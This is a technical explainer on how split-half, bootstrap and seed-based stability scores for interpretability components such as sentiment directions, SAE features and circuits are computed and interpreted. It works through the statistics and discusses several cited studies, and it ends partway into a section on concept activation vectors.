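# Stability and reproducibility measures as evidence for interpretability claims

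## What does it mean to say that a component of a network is stable?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained neural network. Much of it consists of extraction, in which a researcher runs the network on a set of inputs, records the numbers that arise inside it, and derives from them something that looks like a working part, such as a direction that tracks whether a text is friendly or hostile. A component is anything that an interpretability method extracts from a network and treats as part of it, and the extraction method is the procedure that produces the component.

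A component is stable if repeating the extraction with something changed returns nearly the same component. Researchers usually report stability as an agreement score between two or more extractions, and often cite a high score as evidence that they have found something real. How strongly a high score supports that claim depends on what "real" means, which in turn depends on what components are and how they form.

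### Activations and components

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. The list at a given layer is the activation vector, written h(x) for an input x. In a transformer, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude, each layer adds to the list instead of overwriting it. This running sum is called the "residual stream". The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a shared channel through which the parts of the network exchange information.

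A list of d numbers is also an arrow in d-dimensional space, and most of the field thinks in these terms. Single entries often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for directions, which combine many entries with different weights. This approach is based on the linear representation hypothesis, under which a concept corresponds to a fixed direction φ, the projection of h(x) onto φ roughly measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding φ to the activations pushes the network's behaviour towards the concept. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and has known counterexamples.

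The easiest component to build is a concept direction. Suppose a researcher collects a few hundred positive messages and a few hundred negative ones, records the activation vector of each at one chosen layer, and averages the two groups separately. The direction is the difference:

v = (mean of h(x) over the positive messages) − (mean of h(x) over the negative messages)

Whatever occurs equally in both groups cancels out, leaving only what differs on average. The researcher then calls v "sentiment" because of how they sorted the messages, not because of anything in the numbers that make up v.

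With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), nobody picks the concept beforehand. An SAE is a small second network, trained on the activations of the first, that rebuilds each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large learned set: h(x) ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where almost all the α are zero for any one input. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the learned set to a dictionary of concepts, with more entries than the activation vector has numbers. A feature is one entry φ together with α, its strength on each input. Barez and colleagues use "feature" more broadly, for any structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it, though an SAE's training guarantees neither property. A person or another model typically names a feature afterwards by looking through the texts on which it is strongest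 and summarizing them.

Circuits are another kind of component. Researchers represent the network as a graph whose nodes are internal modules or features and whose edges are the flow of information between them. A circuit is a subset of that graph said to carry out a given task, such as choosing the verb form that agrees with a singular or plural noun. To find one, researchers typically replace what flows along an edge with what would have flowed there on a different input, measure how much the output changes, and keep the edges with the largest effect.

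Some methods extract a linear map instead of a direction or a subgraph. A layer's activations affect later outputs nonlinearly, but a matrix called the Jacobian approximates the effect of small changes to the activations on a given prompt. The Jacobian lens averages these matrices over many prompts and uses the result to read out what a layer's activations make the network more likely to produce.

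### Extraction as estimation

Nobody reads any of these components straight off the network's weights. Each depends on which inputs the researcher fed in and on a series of decisions about how to process the resulting numbers. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, work this out for circuits. Take an edge e, a normal input x and an altered input x′. The importance score S(e, x, x′) is the change in the output when the edge carries the value it would have had on x′ while the input itself stays x. For a fixed pair of inputs this is an exact quantity. The researcher, though, wants a circuit for the task in general, and so needs the average of S over every pair of inputs that could exemplify the task:

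μₑ = average of S(e, x, x′) over all such pairs

No one has all the pairs, so the researcher estimates μₑ for each edge by averaging over a finite dataset. The researcher then applies a selection rule with its own settings, such as a threshold below which edges are dropped. The resulting circuit is therefore, in the words of Méloux and colleagues, "not solely a product of the model". Small differences in the estimates can move edges across the threshold and produce visibly different circuits.

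The scheme carries over to other components:

component = extraction method (network, inputs, random seed, analyst's choices)

For the sentiment direction, the target is the difference between the mean activations over all positive and all negative messages of the kind in question. The analyst estimates it from the few hundred collected messages. The seed, the number that fixes a procedure's random steps, doesn't affect v, because averaging the same activations always gives the same result. An SAE, by contrast, starts its training from random numbers, so two runs on identical activations can give different results. The analyst's choices for v include the layer, the token at which to record the activations, the rule for counting a message as positive, and whether to take means or medians.

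Extracting v can be treated as statistical estimation. If the messages are independent draws from one source, the error in a sample average shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the sample size. Two large samples from that source should then give nearly the same v, provided the two groups of messages differ in their average activations. The same would be true if the messages were sorted by length instead of sentiment.

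More data will not resolve every disagreement, however. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when only one answer satisfies the stated criteria. If the criterion is reproducing the network's behaviour on a task, and two different circuits do this equally well, no amount of data will favour one over the other. Méloux and colleagues distinguish this lack of identifiability from estimator instability, an observable change in the result when something in the procedure changes. One would expect instability when a quantity is not identifiable, but it can also come from a small sample or a crude approximation, which a researcher could in principle improve.

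### What a researcher can vary

Each ingredient of the extraction can change while the others stay fixed, and the resulting agreement scores mean different things.

| What changes | What agreement indicates |
|---|---|
| The inputs, drawn again from the same source | The result does not hang on the particular messages collected |
| The inputs, drawn from another source or paraphrased | The component extends beyond the original kind of text |
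| The random seed of the extraction method | The method settles on one answer when the data are the same |
| The analyst's choices, such as the layer or the number of features | The result does not hang on settings that could reasonably have been otherwise |
| The network, trained again from a new starting point | Networks trained alike arrive at similar components |

The most common scores measure stability across inputs from the same source and across seeds. Split-half consistency is the agreement between two components extracted separately from two non-overlapping halves of the inputs. Resampling stability is the agreement across repeated random samples, including bootstrap samples, which are drawn with replacement, so some inputs can appear more than once and others not at all. Seed reproducibility is the agreement between runs on the same inputs with different random starts. The measure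 of agreement depends on the type of component. It is usually the cosine of the angle between two directions, or the share of edges that two circuits have in common.

A component's score on one measure of stability doesn't show how it would score on another. The sentiment direction has perfect seed reproducibility only because it has no seed, and this gives no information about how v would fare with new messages. A paper that calls its component "robust" or "reproducible" has to specify which changes the component was tested against.

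It is also not always obvious that a component should stay the same. Barez and colleagues define stability as robustness to changes in variables "that should not affect the results", such as random seeds, small changes of settings and paraphrases. Deciding which variables should not affect the results requires judgement. With circuits, for example, the altered input x′ may be the original with random noise added. Méloux and colleagues point out that changing the amount of noise, although it looks like a change of settings, changes the experimental question from which edges transmit a small disturbance to which transmit a large one. A different circuit may then be the correct answer. Similarly, if a sentiment direction shifts between private messages and restaurant reviews, the estimate may be poor, or the network may represent approval differently in the two kinds of text. The shift alone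 is not enough to determine which explanation is right.

Low seed reproducibility is ambiguous. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) defines the stability of a single SAE feature as the probability that it reappears, as judged by a cosine rule, in an independently trained SAE. The paper raises two possible explanations for a feature that doesn't reappear: its direction may be missing from the new dictionary, or the new SAE may describe the same region of activation space with a different set of directions. In the second case, a low score reflects how the SAE divides up the activity more than what the network encodes.

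### Three claims about one direction

Suppose the researcher splits the messages in half, extracts a sentiment direction from each half, and finds that the two directions are nearly the same. The researcher might want to draw at least three conclusions.

The repeatability claim is the modest conclusion that the same procedure, run again, returns nearly the same component. For the sentiment direction, this means that a new batch of messages from the same source, sorted by the same rule and recorded at the same layer, would give almost the same v. A split-half score is direct evidence for or against this claim.

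The label claim is that the component encodes the property it is named after. In this example, that means v tracks whether the writer expresses approval, not something that accompanies approval in these messages. The positive messages might be shorter, contain more exclamation marks, or be mostly thank-you notes. A random split puts the same imbalance in both halves, so both directions reflect it and agree more closely as a result. To separate sentiment from punctuation, the researcher needs messages such as complaints with exclamation marks and praise without them.

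The word "reproducible" can blur this difference. Lee and colleagues ask that interpretability methods identify the same mechanisms across runs, which is repeatability. Under the same heading, they ask that an interpretation still hold on inputs unlike those it was based on, which is much closer to a test of the label. A method could identify the same mechanisms in every run and still produce interpretations that fail on new inputs.

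Finally, the unit claim says that the component is a part the network itself computes with, and not one of many equally good ways to divide its activity. For v, this means that later layers use this direction as a single quantity. The claim would be false if the network kept, say, warmth towards people and satisfaction with things as two separate quantities, and the researcher had blended them into v by averaging over messages that contain both. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites a similar requirement from Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of mechanistic interpretability, that explanations should refer to "real entities within the model".

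The geometry of the residual stream makes the unit claim hard to establish. Barez and colleagues explain that no operation there singles out the individual coordinate axes, so rotating the whole coordinate system preserves the relevant computation. Researchers therefore cannot identify the network's own directions from the coordinates alone. For SAEs, *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) lists a similar assumption that authors tend to leave unstated, namely that the SAE recovers the model's true set of features and not an arbitrary rotation of it. An intervention helps but is not enough by itself. If adding a direction v to the activations makes the network write more cheerfully, v has some causal influence on tone, but Barez and colleagues caution that such a direction may be only one of several structures that would have this effect.

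The label claim and the unit claim can fail separately. If v blends warmth and satisfaction, "sentiment" may be a fair description of it even though the network never uses the blend as a single quantity. The network may also use v as a single quantity that turns out to be politeness. People who ask whether researchers have found *the* sentiment direction usually mean both claims. Stability may therefore show that a network encodes something consistently without showing what the component represents or whether it is a unit. The central question about these measures is whether stability can ever show more than this, and with what other evidence.

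### Reliability and validity

Psychologists met the same problem with tests of intelligence and personality, and they describe it in terms of reliability and validity. Reliability is the consistency of scores when the measurement is repeated. The textbook chapter *Validity* explains that validity is a property of how scores are interpreted for a particular use, so the same scores can be valid for one purpose and much less so for another. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) ties the two ideas to two kinds of error. Random error lowers reliability by making results vary from one application to the next, while systematic error damages validity by biasing every application in the same way. For example, an exam with a mistake in its answer key marks down the same correct answers at every sitting, and the exclamation marks in the positive messages are an error of that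 kind.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, say that reliability is agreement between maximally similar ways of measuring a trait, and that validity is represented by agreement between maximally different ones. They treat the two as ends of a continuum. A split-half score is slightly nearer to validity than an immediate repetition of the same test, because the items in the two halves are not quite identical. By this standard, sentiment directions from two halves of one message collection are still very similar measurements, because they share a sorting rule, layer and averaging method. A direction obtained from people's ratings of unrelated texts, by a different extraction method, would be a more independent measurement.

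*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026), which applies validity theory to machine-learning benchmarks, gives the general form of such reasoning as M ∧ A → I, where a measurement M and assumptions A together support an inference I. Stronger inferences from the same measurement need more assumptions. To infer repeatability from a high split-half score, the researcher must assume that the messages are independent draws from a source that will not change. To justify the label, the researcher must also assume that the positive and negative messages differ in nothing else that the network encodes at that layer. The unit claim needs the further assumption that no other way of dividing the activations would account for the network's behaviour equally well.

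## How is split-half consistency computed, and what does a high score show?

Split-half consistency takes little compute, and for a difference-of-means direction, a researcher can estimate the score beforehand. The expected score depends on the size of the average difference between the two groups, how much individual inputs vary around it, and the number of inputs. It does not depend on what causes the difference, so a high score cannot identify the cause.

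### The procedure

Suppose the researcher has 1,000 pairs of messages, each with a positive and a negative message on the same subject, and has already chosen a layer and token position.

1. Shuffle the pairs and divide them into two halves of 500, keeping the two members of a pair together.
2. Run the whole extraction separately on each half. This gives two directions, v₁ and v₂.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of v₁ and v₂.
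4. Repeat with new random partitions, perhaps a hundred times, and report the mean and the spread of the scores.

Repeating the split keeps the result from depending on one particular partition. All hundred partitions reuse the same 1,000 pairs, so the spread in scores measures how much the choice of partition matters, not how much the score would vary with 1,000 new pairs.

Some researchers instead use one fixed partition, typically odd against even positions in a list. *Measuring Psychological States Through Semantic Projection* (Luongo, Marocco and Milano, 2026) splits the sentences of people's written answers about depression and worry this way, so that a change of tone over the course of an answer would not fall entirely in one half. Its axis is a difference of means like v, computed from two sets of anchor phrases, and it stays the same for both halves of the text. The split-half score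 therefore measures how consistently a person's answer lands on a given axis, not whether other anchor phrases would have produced the same axis. A paper that reports "split-half reliability" for a direction may have split either the examples used to compute the direction or the text placed along it.

### The score to expect

For each pair, let d = h(x⁺) − h(x⁻) be the difference between the activation vectors of the positive and the negative message. The direction v is the average of d over the pairs. Let μ be the average of d over all the pairs the source could supply, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of d, which describes how the differences scatter around μ. Its trace, tr(Σ), is the sum of the variances along all coordinates, so it measures the total scatter.

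With m pairs in each half, the two directions are

v₁ = μ + e₁ and v₂ = μ + e₂

where e₁ and e₂ are sampling errors. They average zero, they are independent if the pairs are independent, and each has an expected squared length of tr(Σ)/m, because averaging m pairs divides the variance by m. Multiplying out the dot product gives

v₁ · v₂ = |μ|² + μ · e₁ + μ · e₂ + e₁ · e₂

The last three terms average zero, which leaves |μ|². The expected squared length of either direction is |μ|² + tr(Σ)/m. The cosine is the dot product divided by the two lengths, so

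r ≈ |μ|² / (|μ|² + tr(Σ)/m)

The approximation works well when the scatter is spread over many dimensions, because two independent errors are then nearly perpendicular and their lengths vary little.

The table gives the split-half score for three sample sizes when |μ|² = 1 and tr(Σ) = 100, along with two quantities derived from the score below. A ratio like this is plausible because messages differ in subject, wording and length, and these differences add to the scatter across thousands of coordinates.

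| Pairs per half (m) | Split-half score (r) | Cosine between a half-sample direction and μ | Expected score for two samples of 2m pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 500 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 5,000 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The network and μ are the same in every row. A researcher who used 50 pairs per half might call the direction unstable, while one who used 5,000 might call it highly robust.

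It follows that any mean difference other than zero reaches a high score with enough data. Solving the formula for m shows how much data this takes:

m = (r / (1 − r)) × tr(Σ) / |μ|²

In the example, a score of 0.95 needs 1,900 pairs per half. If μ were a tenth as long, the same score would need 190,000. That many messages would be hard to write by hand, but a language model can easily generate them, so a researcher with a large synthetic dataset should expect high scores even when the groups differ only slightly.

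The cause of the difference matters for the label, but it affects the score only through |μ|². Suppose that sentiment accounts for 0.2 of the squared length of μ and exclamation marks account for the other 0.8, along perpendicular directions. With 500 pairs per half, the score is still 0.83, although μ has a cosine of only 0.45 with the sentiment part. Balancing the exclamation marks across the two groups would remove this confound and make the label more accurate, but the score would drop to 0.50 if the scatter stayed the same.

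The dependence on m also makes scores hard to compare across papers, or across concepts within a paper, when sample sizes differ. A researcher can instead compare |μ|²/tr(Σ), which equals r / (m(1 − r)). This ratio measures the size of the difference relative to the scatter and doesn't depend on sample size. It is 0.01 for all three rows of the table.

### Why bootstrap scores run higher

A bootstrap sample of n pairs, drawn from the n available, contains about 63% of the distinct pairs, so any two samples have about 40% of the original pairs in common. They also inherit the same sampling error from the original collection, because every bootstrap direction scatters around the direction from the full dataset and not around μ. By the same reasoning as before, the expected cosine between two bootstrap directions is

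(|μ|² + tr(Σ)/n) / (|μ|² + 2 tr(Σ)/n)

With 100 pairs in total this comes to 0.67 in the running example. Two fresh samples of 100 pairs would agree at only 0.50.

The gap between the two scores is widest when the groups do not actually differ. If μ is zero, the expected split-half score is zero, but the expected bootstrap score is 0.5. A bootstrap score of 0.6 may therefore be barely higher than noise alone would produce, whereas a split-half score of 0.6 from independent halves usually indicates a real difference between the groups. The bootstrap is better suited to showing how much a result derived from the direction, such as a ranking of messages, would vary under resampling.

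### From half the data to all of it

A split-half score describes directions extracted from half the data, but the researcher will normally go on to use the direction extracted from all of it. Psychologists have the same problem when they split a test into two short ones, and they use the Spearman–Brown formula to predict the reliability of the full-length test from the correlation r between its halves:

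r_full = 2r / (1 + r)

For the direction from 50 pairs per half, r is 0.33 and the Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.5. The earlier formula gives the same value, since tr(Σ)/m is 1 with 100 pairs and 1/(1 + 1) is 0.5. The two agree because doubling the sample halves the error variance, as Spearman–Brown assumes. The corrected value is the predicted agreement between the full-sample direction and a direction from another sample of the same size. A paper should state whether it reports the corrected or uncorrected value, since 0.33 and 0.5 leave different impressions.

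A low split-half score also understates how close the estimates are to μ. Both v₁ and v₂ contain error, so they disagree with each other more than either disagrees with μ. The cosine between v₁ and μ is about |μ| / √(|μ|² + tr(Σ)/m), which is √r. When r is 0.33, each half-sample direction has a cosine of about 0.58 with μ, and the full-sample direction has a cosine of √0.5, or about 0.71. However, μ is only the average difference in this source under this sorting rule, and it includes the difference in exclamation marks.

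The same square root appears in the correction for attenuation, which Charles Spearman introduced in 1904. Measurement error weakens the observed correlation between two quantities, and dividing by the square root of the product of their reliabilities estimates what the correlation would be without the error:

corrected = observed / √(r₁ × r₂)

This correction helps with the earlier case of a sentiment direction that shifts between private messages and restaurant reviews. Suppose the two directions have a cosine of 0.4 and each has a full-sample reliability of 0.5. The corrected cosine is then 0.8, so most of the apparent shift was sampling error.

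The correction depends on accurate reliability estimates. If the researcher had underestimated both reliabilities at 0.3, the corrected cosine would have been 1.33, above the maximum possible value of 1. Luongo and colleagues compared their projection scores with clinical questionnaires and corrected only for the unreliability of the questionnaires, because correcting for the uncertain reliability of a computational measure can inflate the result. For directions, it seems safest to report both the corrected and uncorrected cosines.

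### What inflates the score

The derivation assumed that the errors in the two halves are independent. Near-duplicates break this assumption. If a message appears in one half and a lightly edited copy appears in the other, both directions pick up the same accidental features, and the term e₁ · e₂ no longer averages zero. If the two errors have a correlation of ρ, the expected score becomes

(|μ|² + ρ tr(Σ)/m) / (|μ|² + tr(Σ)/m)

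With 50 pairs per half and ρ = 0.5, the score rises from 0.33 to 0.67. With no true difference, the score would be 0.5.

Shared topics have a similar effect and are harder to notice. If all 1,000 pairs come from ten product categories, a random split puts every category in both halves. The score then shows that the direction is repeatable for these ten categories, but a reader may think it applies to messages in general. To test the broader claim, the researcher can assign each category entirely to one half, as a multilingual study of sentiment directions did with topics. Scores from this blocked split will usually be lower, and the gap between the blocked and random scores indicates how much of the agreement came from shared material.

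A large mean vector common to all activations can also push scores close to 1. Suppose every activation at the chosen layer contains the same vector c, with a squared length of 100, and the researcher skips the subtraction and uses the average activation over the positive messages. If μ is perpendicular to c and the scatter is equal in the two groups, then with 50 messages per half, the averages of the two halves have a cosine of 0.990. But the average over positive messages and the average over *negative* messages have a cosine of 0.985, so almost all of the agreement comes from c. Taking a difference of means cancels c. For components that don't involve a difference, the researcher needs to subtract the overall mean before comparing.

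Researchers often compute the score at every layer and report the best one, which inflates the result even when the halves are clean. If 32 layers all had the same underlying score and their estimates had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest estimate would be about 0.10 too high on average. Neighbouring layers have correlated errors, so the true inflation is probably smaller. Researchers can avoid it by choosing the layer on one set of messages and computing the score on another.

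*The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) shows how much reusing data can matter, although it studies model behaviour rather than components. The researchers placed irrelevant text before benchmark questions and tested whether a model's uncertainty about a question predicts how much its accuracy on that question will change. The rank correlation was 0.66 when they estimated both quantities from the same trials, but 0.21 when they used separate trials for each. An association remained, but about two thirds of the original correlation had come from noise that the two estimates shared.

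### An odd/even test over 32 runs

When an extraction method returns many components, two runs may find the same ones in a different order, so the researcher first has to match them. Picking the best match for each component favours pairs that agree by chance. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, dealt with this by using one half of the data to find each match and the other half to score it.

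They wanted to describe which images VGG-16, an image classifier, represents as similar, in a form they could compare with human judgements. They took 24,102 images of 1,854 objects and recorded the network's activations at its second-to-last layer. For 20 million random triplets of images, they computed which two had the most similar activations and counted the third as the odd one out. They then fitted an embedding that predicts these choices. It describes each image by a small set of non-negative numbers, one per dimension, most of them close to zero. The fitting started from 150 random dimensions and removed those that were close to zero for nearly all images. The network's final embedding had 70 dimensions, and an embedding fitted in the same way to 4.7 million human choices had 68.

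Because the fitting starts from random numbers, Mahner and colleagues ran it 32 times with different seeds. They divided the objects into odd and even sets. For every dimension in a run, they used the odd objects to find the most strongly correlated dimension among the other runs, then correlated the two dimensions on the even objects. To average these correlations, they applied Fisher's z transformation, z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), took the mean, and transformed it back. They used the run with the highest average for all further analyses.

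The paper calls this a split-half reliability test, but it differs from the procedure for the sentiment direction. Every run was fitted to choices about the full set of objects, and the runs differed in their seeds. The test therefore measures reproducibility across seeds, using one half for matching and the other for scoring. It does not show whether a different set of images would produce the same dimensions.

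Keeping the matching separate is good practice, although the gain here was probably modest. With about 70 unrelated candidates and 927 objects (half of the human set), the highest correlation expected by chance would be roughly 0.08. Two other choices may have raised the reported average. Fisher's transformation gives extra weight to very high correlations. For example, it gives an average of 0.92 for values of 0.50 and 0.99, while their ordinary mean is 0.745. Selecting the best of 32 runs also tends to favor one that was somewhat lucky.

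The same study also shows that a reproducible dimension can have a label that describes it only roughly. Twelve participants named the network's dimensions by looking at the images that scored highest on them, and several further checks supported the names. For example, images that the researchers generated to maximise a dimension appeared to fit its name. The comparison with the human embedding was less favourable. On a dimension related to animals, the network gave very low values to some images of animals and high values to cages, mesh and natural objects. A dimension for string-like things showed similar mismatches. Both dimensions came from the most reproducible of 32 runs.

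### Null baselines

A score of 0.3 means little without a null baseline, which is the agreement that unrelated or random components reach under the same matching procedure. This baseline is often not zero.

For a single direction, the researcher can estimate the chance baseline by randomly swapping which message in each pair counts as positive and then repeating the whole split-half procedure. The swapping removes any systematic difference between the two groups, so the scores centre on zero. Their spread depends on how the scatter is distributed across dimensions. If the scatter is equal along all 4,096 dimensions of an activation vector, chance cosines have a standard deviation of about 0.016, so a score of 0.1 is far above chance. If nearly all the scatter lies along ten dimensions, the standard deviation is about 0.32, and a score of 0.1 is well within the range expected by chance. A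 score above this baseline shows only that the two groups differ in some way.

Unrelated non-negative components have a baseline cosine similarity well above zero because their entries cannot cancel. If two unrelated dimensions each assign a weight of 1 to a random half of the images and 0 to the rest, their cosine will be about 0.5. If each assigns a weight of 1 to only a random tenth, the cosine will be about 0.1. Dense components therefore look more reproducible than sparse ones purely because of the arithmetic.

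Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026) corrected for this in a later study from the same group, *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*. They extracted 50 non-negative dimensions from each of 162 vision models and measured how consistently each dimension reappears in the other models. They matched dimensions one to one, so that no dimension could be the match for several others, and scored each match by its squared cosine. For the null baseline, they shuffled the order of the images in one model of each pair, which keeps the values in each dimension but destroys any correspondence between the images. They then rescaled the scores so that 0 means chance agreement.

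The corrected scores ran from 0.0003 to 0.54. Separate runs of the method on the *same* model reached a median of 0.84, so the most widely shared dimensions scored 64% of the realistic maximum. Having both a floor and a ceiling makes these scores much easier to interpret than a bare average. Null baselines matter even more for SAE dictionaries, because each feature has thousands of candidates for its best match.

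### A filter based on signs

Researchers can also use split-half consistency to discard weak findings instead of scoring a component. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) wanted to predict what a language model would learn from a preference dataset before training. Such a dataset contains a chosen response and a rejected one for each prompt, and training makes the model more likely to produce responses like the chosen ones. They used an SAE to describe the responses in 259,842 examples from Dolci, an open dataset.

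They grouped SAE features that tend to be active together into 814 feature clusters. They then grouped the examples into 512 data clusters according to which features appeared in either response, regardless of which response was chosen. Grouping the examples by the difference between chosen and rejected responses would have built the effect into the groups. For each pair of a data cluster and a feature cluster, they calculated how much more often the features appeared in chosen than in rejected responses, then subtracted the same quantity for examples outside the data cluster. The result, Δ, is positive if the features are more strongly associated with chosen responses inside the data cluster than outside it.

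The split-half check divided the examples into even and odd rows and recomputed Δ in each half. A combination passed if Δ had the same sign in both halves and was not practically zero in either. Passing combinations were then ranked by the smaller of their two effects, so one with effects of 0.30 and 0.02 would rank below one with 0.12 and 0.10. Feature clusters with fewer than 10 features and data clusters with fewer than 25 examples were also excluded.

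Agreement in sign is a very weak requirement. If a combination has no true effect, its signs in the two halves will still match half the time by chance. There are 416,768 possible combinations before the size limits apply, so even if none of them had a true effect, around 208,000 would pass. Most of the useful filtering must therefore come from the ranking, which requires an effect of some size in both halves.

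Splitting the data into even and odd rows has another weakness. Bhalla and colleagues introduce the check because their statistical test treats examples as independent, which may overstate the evidence when examples share topics, templates or sources. But examples that share a template will usually fall in both halves, so an effect that comes from one template can replicate perfectly across them. Assigning each template or source entirely to one half would have addressed the concern more directly. Both halves also used the same SAE and the same two sets of clusters, so the check measures the repeatability of Δ but not of the feature clusters.

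Bhalla and colleagues found stronger support by training Llama-3.1-8B on the dataset. They sampled responses before and after training and compared the actual change in each feature cluster with the predicted change. The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variance (R² = 0.9). The analysis had also indicated that Dolci rewards compliance with some unsafe requests, and the model scored lower on a safety evaluation after training.

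## Do concept directions and averaged Jacobians stay the same when the inputs change?

Concept directions and averaged Jacobians are both averages over sampled inputs, so their agreement across samples should rise towards 1 as the samples get larger. Researchers often estimate directions from a few dozen examples, and agreement at that sample size ranges from about 0.1 to almost 0.9. Jacobian lenses are estimated from larger samples and score higher, partly because of what the averaging removes.

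### Directions from a few dozen pairs

In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) measured the split-half consistency of sentiment directions in English, Hausa and Yoruba. For each language they used 100 pairs of messages, with four pairs on each of 25 topics. Each pair contained a pleased message and an annoyed one. They ran the messages through three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 and through Jacaranda Health's AfroLlama.

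They kept all four pairs on a topic in the same half. They used ten topics to find the layer with the highest agreement and the other fifteen to compute the reported score, which they averaged over 100 random splits of those fifteen into groups of seven and eight. Each direction therefore came from 28 or 32 pairs.

The table gives the range over the four models, with activations recorded at the last token of each message. Said and colleagues measured accuracy with a linear probe, a simple classifier they trained to tell pleased from annoyed messages at the same layer. Chance accuracy is 0.5.

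| Language | Split-half agreement | Probe accuracy | Tokens per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.74–0.87 | 0.97–1.00 | 1.1 |
| Hausa | 0.59–0.76 | 0.77–0.87 | 1.8–2.0 |
| Yoruba | 0.10–0.40 | 0.63–0.74 | 2.6–2.9 |

Said and colleagues redivided the topics twenty times, and the languages ranked in this order in all 77 comparisons where each language had a usable layer. The comparisons reuse the same messages, so they are not 77 independent replications. Agreement is lower in the languages whose words split into more tokens, but the three languages also differ in other ways, including how much of the training data was in each, so the study cannot separate the possible causes.

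In the smallest Gemma model, the Yoruba directions had an agreement score of only 0.101, yet the probe classified 62.5% of messages correctly. Said and colleagues conclude that successful classification does not guarantee a reproducible direction. The low score also doesn't show that the model lacks a consistent sentiment direction in Yoruba. By the formula for the expected cosine, matching the English score of 0.852 in the same model would take about fifty times as much Yoruba data. The 95% interval for the Yoruba score runs from −0.100 to 0.302, so the data are also compatible with no agreement at all. The probe's accuracy makes that less likely, because a linear probe generally cannot beat chance unless the two groups have different averages.

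The probes are a clearer case of high accuracy with modest agreement. A probe's weights also form a direction, which researchers often use. On English messages in the same small model, the probe was 98.3% accurate, but the weights from the two halves had a cosine of 0.516, compared with 0.858 for differences of means. Differences of means agreed better in all 23 combinations of model, language and way of recording activations that had a usable layer. With thousands of dimensions and about sixty messages, many boundaries separate the two groups, and a small change in the messages can change which one training finds. However, Said and colleagues chose the layers based on how well differences of means agreed, which may have put the probes at a disadvantage.

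The layer with the most repeatable direction did not reliably give the best classification. Said and colleagues also chose a layer purely for probe accuracy, using the ten selection topics. With last-token activations, each of these two layers did better on the test topics in four of twelve combinations of model and language, and they tied in the other four. The differences never exceeded about four percentage points. The gap could be much larger when they averaged activations over all the tokens of a message. In the largest Gemma model, the most repeatable layer for English was layer 3, where the probe reached 75.0%, while the layer chosen for accuracy reached 96.7%. The choice of layer can also depend heavily on how the topics are divided. For Yoruba in the smallest Gemma model, the 18 usable divisions led to 12 different layers.

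Similar sample sizes are common in other studies. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes on OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, to separate moral sentences from matched neutral ones. Each probe covered one of six categories from Moral Foundations Theory, such as care versus harm or loyalty versus betrayal, and Reblitz-Richardson used its weights as the direction for that category. Each category had 32 training pairs, and each activation vector had 2,048 numbers.

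To test stability, Reblitz-Richardson drew 200 bootstrap samples of the 32 pairs, retrained the probe on each, and computed the cosine between the new direction and the one from the full data. The paper treats a direction as stable if the average cosine is at least 0.8. The averages were 0.74 to 0.80 in layers 0 to 5 and above 0.80 in layers 6 to 15, except for one category at one layer (0.792). Accuracy was near perfect almost everywhere, so it did little to distinguish stable layers from unstable ones.

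These cosines are less impressive than they look, because the full-data direction already contains every pair in the bootstrap sample. For a difference of means over n pairs, with sampling variance s = tr(Σ)/n, the expected value is about

√((|μ|² + s) / (|μ|² + 2s))

If the groups do not differ, μ is zero and the formula still gives 0.71. A value of 0.80 corresponds to a cosine of only about 0.44 between directions from two fresh samples of 32 pairs, and 0.74 corresponds to about 0.17. These conversions are rough because probe weights are not differences of means. A null baseline from swapped labels would be more exact.

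The noise affects the paper's main result, the angles between the six directions. In the more stable layers their average cosine was about 0.26, which Reblitz-Richardson takes to mean that the model keeps the categories distinct but related. If the reliability of each direction were 0.44, correcting for attenuation would raise the average to about 0.6. That is still well below 0.95, the paper's threshold for treating the categories as collapsed into one, but the categories would be much less distinct than they appear at 0.26.

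### A repeatable direction for message length

Said and colleagues also checked whether their sentiment directions might reflect message length. For each pair, they averaged the two activation vectors, which removes most of the sentiment difference. They then subtracted the mean for pairs with fewer words than the median from the mean for pairs with more, which gave a direction for length. The length overlap is the absolute cosine between this direction and the sentiment direction, and they accepted a layer only if the overlap was below 0.15.

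Without this rule, the procedure would have picked layer 2 of AfroLlama for Yoruba messages when averaging over all tokens. The direction found there in both halves was almost exactly the length direction, with a length overlap of 0.997. Its split-half agreement on the selection topics was 0.943, a score that a paper might offer as evidence for a robust sentiment direction.

One possible cause is the special tokens that a tokenizer adds to a text, which Said and colleagues included in the average. If such a token has a much larger activation than ordinary words, it affects the average more in a short message than in a long one. Even a slight difference in length between pleased and annoyed messages could then determine most of the direction. This is speculative, but it would explain why the problem appeared when they averaged over tokens.

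The 0.15 limit is a judgement call. Varying it from 0.10 to 0.25 changed which layer was chosen, or whether any layer was usable, for eight of the 24 combinations of model, language and recording method. The check also covers only length, and a researcher has to think of any other confound before testing for it.

### New examples and new sources

Collecting more inputs reduces sampling error only for the inputs that the researcher resamples. Concept activation vectors, a common kind of direction in image models, illustrate this. To get a vector for "striped", a researcher trains a linear classifier to separate the activations of striped images from those of random images, and takes the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. Researchers have plenty of random images but few good examples of a concept.

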